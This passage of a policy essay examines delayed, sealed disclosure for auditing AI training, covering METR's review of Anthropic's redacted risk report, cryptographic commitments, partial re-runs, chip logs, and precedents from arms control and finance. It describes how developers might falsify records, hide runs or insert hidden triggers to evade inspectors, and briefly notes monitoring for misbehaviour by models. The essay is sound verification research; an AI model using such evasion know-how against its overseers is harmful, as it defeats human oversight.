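METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

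The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had less reason to think so. The public statement may have been true, but it left out an uncertainty that a reader checking for compliance would have wanted to know about.

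METR published this criticism even though Anthropic controlled the release of non-public information. That is encouraging for inspections in which outsiders see the evidence and publish mainly their conclusions. It is weaker evidence about inspections between rival states, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and METR does not build competing models.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had already depended substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Anthropic had not asked for any specific redactions that METR needed to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

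#### Did Anthropic later publish something it had redacted?

Mowshowitz's post on OpenAI's chart quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. Calvin had no private information, but METR had access to measurements of pretraining, and losses would be an obvious thing to check.

If Calvin was right, Anthropic published on 4 December at least part of what it had withheld on 5 November. The figures would hardly have become safe to publish in 29 days, so Anthropic would have been reacting to OpenAI's disclosure and to pressure to do the same. This would support an agreement under which all developers disclose the same kind of detail on the same day.

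### Parliament's request for the full report

Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He asked for the complete version of METR's assessment by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the company could provide neither the full report nor the omitted material because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In the letter, White explained the redactions as a whole rather than individually and gave no date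 for releasing any of them.

On the same day Byrne (2026) asked again, this time for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee. White's reply had not distinguished between the two. White's stated concern, that disclosure would speed up other AI developers, applies to a committee only if its members or staff leak the material or the government passes it on.

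Anthropic had already let METR's staff see the evidence while it was new, so it does not consider all access too dangerous. It appears to care at least as much about who sees the information, and whether they can pass it on, as about how old it is. Access may be harder to arrange for a committee of politicians than for a small technical team that has negotiated its terms in advance. It would be harder still for a foreign government's inspectors, and a delay might make more difference for them.

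## How would a later audit of sealed training records work?

Anthropic conceded that its redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. If the company had sealed the underlying evidence at the time and published a commitment to it, someone could still check that work years later. Since 2023, researchers have designed most of the steps of such an audit. They were mostly planning for inspections done promptly, but the steps would be much the same after a delay.

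1. While training a model, the developer saves its code, its data in the order the model sees them, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. These copies are checkpoints, and the training between two of them is a segment.
2. The chips log brief traces of their activity.
3. Within days, the developer publishes a commitment to all these records, then encrypts and stores them.
4. When the lag ends, a random draw picks some of the segments, and the developer opens them.
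5. A computer that both sides trust starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. The same computer checks whether the records comply with the agreement and reports a verdict, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail".

### How a fingerprint fixes a record

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. A developer that publishes the string today can therefore prove two years later that a file is the original, and until then inspectors can learn almost nothing about the file from the string.

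A fingerprint alone would not hide a short or predictable record. If a developer committed to the sentence "this run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations", a rival could fingerprint the same sentence with every plausible number until one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping that number secret until the record is opened.

The idea of sealing a whole declaration and opening it in stages comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored it for warhead stockpiles. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied it to North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start, but such a list would have served as a target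 map if the talks had failed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list on the first day and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

The scheme arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. The state fingerprints each entry, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, repeating until only one is left. Publishing that last fingerprint commits the state to every entry. To open one entry, the state reveals it along with the few other fingerprints needed to recompute the published one. In a training record with 1,000 segments, opening one segment would take ten extra fingerprints, or 320 bytes, and would reveal nothing about the content of the other 999.

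Philippe and colleagues also put entries in layers. The outer layer might give a site's location and type, together with the fingerprint of an inner layer that lists the warheads there. An AI agreement could use layers to set a separate disclosure delay for each kind of detail. The outer layer might contain the dates of a run and the number of chips, the next one the sources of the data, and the innermost one the code and weights. This would work better than a single opening date because some training details stay sensitive much longer than others.

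Two additions establish when a developer made a commitment. If the sealed file has to include a random number that inspectors have just issued, the developer cannot have prepared the commitment before that day. And if each week's commitment includes a fingerprint of the previous one, replacing one week's records later would require replacing every commitment since. The developer can then falsify records only in the short time between training and the next commitment.

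A long lag also gives mathematicians more time to break the hash function. Researchers have already broken an older function, SHA-1, by producing two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. Experts had expected that break for years, so if the same happened to the function in use, there would probably be time to commit to the same records again with a newer one. Philippe and colleagues also suggest letting each side propose a function and combining the two, so that the seal holds as long as either function remains unbroken.

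These schemes are still proposals, but arms-control researchers continue to develop them. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a state could show that its missile silos were empty. The state would first seal its declaration. A public source of random numbers would then determine which silos to open, and satellites would photograph them. AI training records would also need to be sealed before the selection, because a developer that knew which segments inspectors would choose could record those accurately and falsify the rest.

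### Re-running part of the training

A fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors could check this by repeating the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes re-running only selected segments. It adapts this method from proof-of-learning, a technique for showing that someone trained the model they claim to own.

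Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them at random. Each draw misses the falsification with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one in 10 re-runs | In 50 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
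| 5% | 40% | 92% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 230 |

If the run has 1,000 segments, re-running 45 of them takes 4.5% of the original computation and re-running 230 takes 23%. Random sampling therefore works well against large lies but poorly against small ones. A developer that used twice the permitted computation would have to falsify much of its record or omit much of the run from it, while one that added a small amount of forbidden data about pathogens might need to falsify only a few segments.

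Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that need so little compute that inspectors could apply them to every segment of a training run. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and divided the run into 18 segments. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. Their main test therefore checks whether each checkpoint shows the largest improvement on the data from the segment just before it, as a real one should. Fake checkpoints, such as those made by averaging two real ones, show no such improvement. Testing 1% of the data is enough, and the new tests together use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

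The memorisation test can't find data that the developer added without declaring, because inspectors have no copy of those data to test. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single segment, in one case program code equal to 5% of the segment. The weights moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the falsification. Three random re-runs would have had a one-in-six chance of including that segment. A developer could hide the unusual movement by leaving out an equal amount of declared data, but the memorisation test can reveal the omission.

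These methods have two serious gaps. They miss modest additions in a few segments, so they cannot yet find copyright violations or hidden triggers. They also don't cover reinforcement learning. To stop a developer from inventing a false history that ends in the right weights, Choi and colleagues derive the model's starting weights and the order of its data from fingerprints of the data. If anyone changes a single bit of the data, the order changes completely. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order in advance. Reinforcement learning, the method behind o1 and later reasoning models, is thus one of the hardest to audit. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it cheat, but this check is much less precise.

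Baker and colleagues also consider false code. A developer could submit a "training" program that simply copies finished weights out of a file labelled as data. Re-running it would reproduce every checkpoint perfectly. They propose requiring the code to have the form of real training, in which

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ).

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*, each *g* is a gradient (the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the model's error), and *u* is a short, simple function. Inspectors would run each part of the program separately, so that no part could pass finished weights to another.

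Tests invented during the delay before disclosure could expose either kind of falsification, but this deters cheating only if the punishment would still matter by then. Inspectors can also keep some existing tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Shavit points out that a developer must then commit to its record without knowing what inspectors will check.

*OVIG* and *AIBoMGen* describe early versions of parts of the procedure. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a customer commits to its checkpoints, a committee re-runs random intervals, and the company receives payment only if every re-run interval passes. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically fingerprints and signs training records, but so far handles only simple models that classify images or work on tables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says proof of training still needs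 research and development. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four of eight leading proposals for AI agreements include proof of training, while seven include on-site inspectors.

### Runs that nobody declared

An audit of sealed records cannot find a training run that the developer left out. Philippe and colleagues faced the same problem with secret nuclear sites. They divided the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and gave each one an entry in the tree, though they expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If American intelligence suspected a location, North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site there, without revealing any other entry. If it had not declared one, inspectors would visit.

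The equivalent for AI would be an entry for each data centre every week, even when it was idle. Inspectors also need a reason to suspect a particular place, which Shavit's chip logs are meant to provide. At random moments, software built into each chip would pause the chip's work and fingerprint the part of the model in its memory. The developer would have to assign every fingerprint to a declared training run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips to confirm that the owner still had them, had reported their logs and had not tampered with the chips.

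Inspecting a small share of an owner's chips would be enough to catch a very large run. To have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year if the owner had 100,000, and about 6,000 if it had 10 million. These figures assume chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 that log a fingerprint every ten days on average. Faster chips would require more inspections, because fewer of them could do the same run.

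Most of this work can be done before the lag ends. Without seeing any code or data, inspectors can count chips and check that each fingerprint is assigned to a declared run. The later audit would test whether the developer assigned the fingerprints truthfully. An agreement could therefore let inspectors search for undeclared runs immediately and delay only their access to the sealed records of declared ones.

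The chips that most data centres already use may not be secure enough for such logs. One alternative is to record the traffic between computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that splits the light in optical cables and commits to everything that passes through. Both sides could use it without trusting the same processor, and a demonstration version should cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. An audit could still miss chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit relies on tracking new chips from the factory, but manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023 without tracking them.

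### When an honest re-run gives a different result

Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its checkpoints exactly. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and small differences grow as training continues. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the re-run with the record using the ratio

‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖).

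*W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W*₁ is the reported checkpoint at its end, and *Ŵ* is the result of the re-run. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. A ratio of 0.05 means the re-run and the reported checkpoint differ by 5% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. Inspectors accept the segment if the ratio is below an agreed limit.

A strict limit causes false alarms. If each honest segment has a 1% chance of failing, an audit of 45 segments has a 36% chance of producing at least one failure. Repeating each failed segment would reduce that chance to under 0.5%, provided the errors were independent. A loose limit makes cheating easier to hide, and Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights might be enough to insert a hidden trigger. A better solution would be to make training exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues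 note that Google DeepMind did this for its first Gemini models, although it can slow training on Nvidia's chips.

Delay makes re-running harder because inspectors need hardware that behaves like the original. Shavit thought each type of chip might need its own trusted cluster. After three years the developer may have scrapped the chips it used, and the software may no longer run on newer ones. An agreement with a long lag would have to require keeping a small working cluster of every chip generation. I have not seen this requirement in any of the proposals.

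A failed segment should not immediately count as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then sample the suspicious part more heavily, and only then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. Switching off the chips makes little sense for a run that ended two years earlier, unless the model is still in use.

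### Lost records, refusals and theft

Storage is a manageable expense. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint with the information needed to resume training might take up 14 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up 14,000 terabytes. Baker and colleagues quote a price of $90 for an ordinary two-terabyte drive, so each copy of all 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $630,000. Professional storage would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on the training run.

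Keeping copies in several places protects against accidental loss. If each of three stores has a 2% chance of losing its copy, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is eight in a million. The losses would not be independent if the developer wanted the records gone, or if a court ordered it to delete them, as in the settlement over Anthropic's pirated books.

A guilty developer may prefer to lose its records or refuse to open them. Suppose a proven violation carries a penalty *P*, and opening the records would prove it with probability *d*. The expected penalty for opening them is then *dP*, so the developer will open them only if the penalty for refusing is at least as large. If *d* is 90%, the penalty for refusing must be at least 90% of *P*. Shavit similarly argues that refusing to cooperate would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. But a government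 may refuse for other reasons, as Iraq did in the 1990s, and a developer may refuse because its secrets have stayed valuable for longer than it expected.

Negotiators could instead make it harder to refuse, in three ways.

Splitting the encryption key among several holders would take the decision to open the records away from the developer. Standard methods can divide a key into five parts so that any three open the records and any two reveal nothing. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being unwilling or unable to help, there is a 0.9% chance that three or more fail and the records stay sealed. The chance of an early leak is also 0.9% if each holder independently has a 10% chance of wrongly disclosing its part. But governments and their allies don't act independently. If each side holds two parts and a neutral country holds the fifth, the neutral country effectively decides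 whether the records are opened. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a related idea, in which a training run can start only after several parties have signed. It reports no prototype, and one open question is what to do when a signatory does not respond.

Keys are useless if the developer has the only copy of the encrypted records, so a neutral third party could keep another. Both sides would have to trust the custodian's security for years, and it would be an obvious target for intelligence agencies.

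Time-locked encryption lets auditors open the records when the lag ends without anyone's cooperation. The developer hides the key behind a very long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers does not speed it up. Someone has to keep a computer working on the calculation for the entire lag. The opening date is also uncertain. If faster chips halve the time for each step, a lock meant to last two years opens after one. Nobody can extend the lock if the records turn out to be dangerous. Time-locked encryption therefore seems better as a backup for split keys than as the main method.

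All three methods reveal the records to whoever opens them, so an agreement should require that the key be sent only to the trusted computer that does the re-running. Inspectors would also have to confirm at the start that the encrypted file contained the records and not random numbers, perhaps by opening a few segments early.

Theft is a particular concern because the checkpoints are model weights, which a thief could use immediately. Keeping them in the developer's own vault adds the least risk, since the company has to protect those weights anyway, but it also makes it easiest for the company to refuse to hand them over for an audit. A foreign custodian makes refusal harder but increases the risk of theft.

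Storing less data would reduce both dangers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a list of fingerprints to choose which items the developer must keep, without seeing the data. For example, inspectors could draw 50 of 1,000 segments right after the developer commits to them all, then let it delete the rest. The developer could not exploit the choice because it would already have committed to every segment. But nobody could later apply a new test to the other 950 segments, so the audit would lose one of the main benefits of waiting.

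### When would better proofs make delay unnecessary?

If inspectors learn only a verdict, they have little reason to delay the audit. A trusted cluster could limit what they learn in this way. In Shavit's 2023 design, the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. Harack and colleagues thought a data centre that both sides had verified could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Scher and Thiergart called the necessary computers "a tall order".

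Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a shared cluster. They let someone prove a statement about hidden data, for example that a secret program produced a certain result, without revealing anything else. Shavit considered them too inefficient for training large models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that inspectors draw random samples from committed records and check them in isolated rooms, but switch to zero-knowledge proofs if these become the better choice.

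Proofs about a finished model are already fairly quick. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor picks the test questions, then proves how well the model did without revealing the weights. For the operations the method covers, this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. Such proofs could soon be enough to check compliance with limits on model capabilities, but they don't show how much computation or which data the developer used to train the model.

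Liang and colleagues avoid proving the training because it would take far too long. A model of that size might train on 260 billion tokens, or about 500 million sequences of 512. Each sequence takes 131 seconds to prove, so one computer would need about 2,100 years to prove them all, and this would cover only the model's predictions, not the changes to its weights. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a developer followed a declared procedure, but it covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of an existing model. Verifying a ban on certain data requires a stronger proof that the developer used nothing beyond the declared data.

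Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. But developers would probably accept zero-knowledge proofs only if they added no more than a few per cent to the cost of training. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. The participants considered proofs about inference, the everyday running of a finished model, much closer to being practical.

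In the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production systems come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic and has already found one rare, harmless fault as a result. It now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it can get enough assurance without a strict proof. The prototype could help show that the model a company sells is the one inspectors audited, but it cannot show how the company trained that model.

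Anthropic has another goal that may matter more for a later audit: to have complete, central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. The main purpose is to detect theft, sabotage and misbehaviour by its own staff and models. An audit would need much the same records, so a developer that already keeps them for its own security would have less to do to comply.

Delayed disclosure would become unnecessary for a particular rule once a developer could prove compliance at an acceptable cost and inspectors could account for all the developer's chips. This may happen sooner for a cap on computation than for a ban on certain data, because a cap is easier to define precisely. Sealed records would still be useful after that. If inspectors thought of a new question years later, the developer could answer it with a new proof about the old commitment, without opening the records.

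## How have arms control and financial regulation chosen their delays?

A sealed training record needs an opening date, and proposals for AI audits give little basis for choosing one. Other fields have been setting such dates for decades. Arms-control treaties, banking law, securities rules and computer security customs all delay the disclosure of some secrets, by 45 days to more than two years. Few of these delays seem to be based on an estimate of how long the secret stays valuable.

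### Missile-test telemetry

During a test flight, a ballistic missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground. This telemetry shows, for example, how fast each stage accelerates and when the missile releases its warheads. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, and attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry helped each side check both the throw-weight and the warhead numbers. The treaty therefore banned encryption on almost all test flights and required the testing side to hand over its recordings.

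The original deadline was 50 days after the test, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. The two sides later extended it to 65 days, as the amended text in the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* shows. The tapes came with the information needed to decode them and a profile of the missile's acceleration, accurate to within 0.1 m/s² and sampled at least five times a second.

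This lag kept very little secret, because the other side could record most of the signals during the flight. It mainly gave the testing side time to copy the tapes, merge recordings from several tracking stations and write the explanations.

The live broadcast also made the tapes harder to falsify. While a warhead's casing, or re-entry vehicle, falls through the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks radio signals, so the treaty let the vehicle store its measurements on board. When possible, the testing side had to broadcast what the same vehicle measured before and after the blackout, partly so that the other side could check that the tapes were authentic. The broadcast thus served part of the purpose that a published fingerprint would serve for a training record.

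#### New START

Russia resisted a similar rule in New START, the successor treaty that took effect in February 2011. It was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so equal disclosure would have revealed more about Russia. The United States also needed the data less than before, because the new treaty did not limit throw-weight or count warheads by what a missile had carried in tests. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify compliance. To build confidence, the two governments agreed to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches on each side, with a limit of five a year.

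The timetable followed the calendar year. Under the original rules, described in *New START ABA*, the two sides met within the first 65 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches. In 2015 they extended this to 120 days, in an agreement reproduced with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media and/or Telemetric Information Playback Equipment* (2012). The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, gave each side 60 days after the joint decision to deliver the recordings. If the decision came on the last day for discussion, the delivery deadline fell about four to 16 months after launch under the original rules, and about six to 18 months after launch under the 2015 rules. Launches on 31 December and 1 January could therefore have disclosure dates a year apart, although their telemetry was equally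 sensitive.

The Congressional Research Service notes that data gathered under START stay useful for as long as the two countries deploy the same weapons, which can mean decades, so a longer delay would not have made the telemetry harmless. New START protected secrets mainly by limiting what each side shared. The exchange left out all data from re-entry vehicles, and the data it did include ended at the command to separate the part of the missile that releases them. START had required data on how that part accelerated and when it released each vehicle.

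Each side also chose which of its launches to share. Before any launch it might share, it had to announce the radio frequencies, and it had to leave the signals unencrypted. It could encrypt every other test, so a country could keep the flight of a sensitive new missile out of the exchange. An audit of AI training would be much weaker under the same rule, because the developer could choose which segments inspectors opened.

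For launches in each year from 2011 to 2018, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* provided for the exchange of data on one launch per side, or eight launches in a period when the cap allowed up to 40. After the first decision, The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, argued that exchanging data on a single launch set a bad precedent and reduced any transparency value the exchange would have had. One new recording a year still provides some information about a missile, but a side that chooses which launch to share reveals little about the tests it most wants to hide.

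The telemetry exchange ended before the treaty did. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in the treaty, and the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) stated that the United States would not provide telemetry on its own. Because each exchange needed a new joint decision, Russia could block exchanges by refusing to meet. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) confirms that none took place in 2024.

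New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal basis for resuming the exchange, the limits on warheads and launchers, and the ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this left the two countries' strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

Delayed disclosure has a particular weakness here because the agreement must still be working on the release date. If relations collapse after a year, an inspecting side that accepted a two-year lag may never see the first year's records. Splitting the decryption key among several holders would help only if the inspected government could not also block those holders.

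### Reconstructing South Africa's weapons programme

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before inspectors arrived. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. No rule set this delay, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the country had joined in 1991, did not oblige it to reveal past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

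The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally tries to detect missing nuclear material within a month to a year, but in South Africa some of the operations it had to check were about 15 years old. By the end of 1989, the country had completed six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors worked backwards from the material that remained.

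The inspectors' main method was to account for uranium-235, the kind of uranium that makes a bomb work. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but does not create it, so the amount entering a plant should equal the amount in its products, waste and known losses. In 1992 the amounts did not match at either of the country's two enrichment plants. Inspectors then examined many thousands of operating records from the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, and technical reports on its unusual chemical losses. By September 1993 they judged that the pilot plant's uranium balance was consistent and that the plant could not have produced amounts at odds with the official declaration. Transfer records also showed that the weapon builders had returned the highly enriched uranium supplied to them.

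Other questions remained unanswered. The inspectors had given lower priority to the second plant, which was designed to make low-enriched uranium, and had not yet explained the mismatch there. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because officials considered it ordinary metal. No one had documented the dismantling of the first device, which was built to demonstrate the country's capability in an underground test. The IAEA could report only that it had no information suggesting that hidden sites existed.

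By the day before de Klerk's announcement, South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings and photographs that revealed sensitive dimensions, and keeping the archive records for only three more months in case they needed clarification. A bomb design can help someone else build a bomb decades later, so keeping it as evidence for future inspectors also preserves that risk. AI training methods that make weapons easier to build would create the same conflict.

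An inspector of past AI training would lack two advantages that the IAEA had in South Africa. The first was cooperation from a government that wanted to prove it had disarmed. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) stresses how much the inspections relied on South African help in reaching closed plants and old operating archives. The second was physical evidence, since uranium and its waste remain after a plant closes. A chip used in a forbidden training run looks much like one used for a permitted job.

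The check on the plant's capacity does have a counterpart in AI. Inspectors could compare the computation in declared training runs with the most that a developer's chips could have done. Suppose the chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a year and inspectors could account for their use to within 5%. The remaining 5% could still hide a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Old business records would probably be too imprecise to rule out any but the largest violations, which is a strong reason to make and seal detailed records during training.

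### Federal Reserve loans

When a bank in difficulty borrows from the US Federal Reserve, people who learn of the loan may conclude that the bank is about to fail, an effect economists call stigma. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that when newspapers listed some of the banks that had borrowed from a government lender in 1932, depositors withdrew more money from those banks than from borrowers that were not listed. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) estimated that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing loan facility, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

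Many members of Congress wanted to know who had received public money in that crisis, and the news company Bloomberg sued for the names. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to disclose later loans after a delay. For each discount-window loan, it must publish the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral at the end of the eighth calendar quarter after the one in which it made the loan, a lag of 24 to 27 months. For a special emergency facility, it must publish one year after it ends the facility's authorisation. The chair may publish earlier if this would serve the public interest without harming the lending.

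The emergency rule requires disclosure 12 months after a facility closes. If a facility stays open for 18 months, the first borrower is named 30 months after borrowing and the last borrower 12 months after. The Federal Reserve therefore avoids naming borrowers while the facility is operating, however long it stays open. An AI agreement could likewise tie disclosure to a model's withdrawal from service, for details that stay sensitive until then.

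Congress set a shorter delay for itself. Within seven days of authorising emergency assistance, the Federal Reserve must send two congressional committees a report that names the recipients. If the Fed chair requests it in writing, only the leaders of those committees may see the names. This is close to what Byrne asked of Anthropic, which refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted assessment. A delay for the public doesn't have to apply to an overseer that can keep the information confidential.

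Publishing old loans seems to do little harm. Kleymenova, in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, studied the crisis loans disclosed in 2011 as a result of Bloomberg's lawsuit, which were then between one and about three and a half years old. The borrowers' cost of capital fell afterwards, perhaps because investors had feared worse. But banks also began to hold more cash and similar assets, apparently to avoid borrowing from the discount window again. The prospect of disclosure can therefore change behaviour even if the disclosure itself is harmless. A developer that expects an audit might likewise take fewer risks or keep fewer records.

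It is hard to tell whether a lag of about two years is long enough to remove stigma, because lending depends mostly on how much trouble banks are in. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, discount-window lending reached a record of about $153 billion, even though the banks knew the Federal Reserve would publish their names in 2025.

A two-year delay suits bank loans better than AI training records. Disclosing a loan immediately could cause a panic that destroys the bank in days, but two years later the bank has usually either recovered or failed. A competitor also can't use an old loan to improve its own business, whereas a two-year-old training record may still contain a technique that works in the newest model.

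### Investment managers' holdings

Large investment managers in the United States must publish what they own within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The rule comes from section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1975 to create a public record of institutional investors' holdings. It applies to managers with at least $100 million in certain securities, mostly listed shares. Managers want to keep their holdings secret because rivals could use their research without paying for it, or push up the price while they are still buying.

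The lag between purchase and disclosure depends on when in the quarter the manager bought. A holding acquired on 1 January and kept until the end of March may stay secret until 15 May, about four and a half months later, while one acquired on 31 March may stay secret for only 45 days. Shares that a manager buys and sells within the same quarter never appear. An AI agreement that relied on quarterly snapshots of chip use would have the same gap, and a violator would have an obvious reason to schedule its work between snapshots.

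The 45-day deadline looks like a compromise between prompt disclosure and the managers' interests. In 2013 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange and two associations representing listed companies' officers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to cut it to two business days. They argued that technology had made the long wait unnecessary. The SEC did not make that change.

Studies of mutual funds, which have separate disclosure rules, show that even old holdings can be worth copying. *Copycat Funds* (Frank, Poterba and colleagues, 2004) simulated funds that bought whatever expensive, actively managed funds had last disclosed. Mutual funds then disclosed their holdings only every six months. The copies saved the cost of research and, after expenses, earned about as much as the originals. In 2004 the SEC made mutual funds disclose every quarter, with a 60-day lag. *Better than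 the Original?* (Verbeek and Wang, 2013) found that copying became relatively more successful after this change.

Information about some holdings stays valuable for much longer than 45 days. Managers can ask the SEC to keep positions confidential. In *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2013) studied such positions that were disclosed late and found that they performed unusually well for up to 12 months. Managers had evidently identified in advance some of the positions that would be worth hiding for longer.

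This makes a short standard lag with longer exceptions more attractive for AI than one lag for everything. But the SEC can read a manager's request for an exception and judge it, while a foreign inspector could not judge whether a training technique deserved a longer lag without learning something about it. A developer would also have a strong incentive to claim the exception for its whole record. A neutral reviewer might help, if both sides could find one they trusted.

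Shareholdings go out of date roughly as fast as many training details, in weeks to about a year, but they are much easier to copy. Anyone with money can buy the same shares within minutes of reading the filing, whereas an AI developer needs engineers, chips and usually a new training run to copy a rival's training details. The same delay should therefore protect an AI developer somewhat better than it protects an investor, at least against rivals that are short of chips.

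### Software flaws

When researchers find a security flaw in someone else's software, they usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later. The delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers can use the published details, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to do so. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed.

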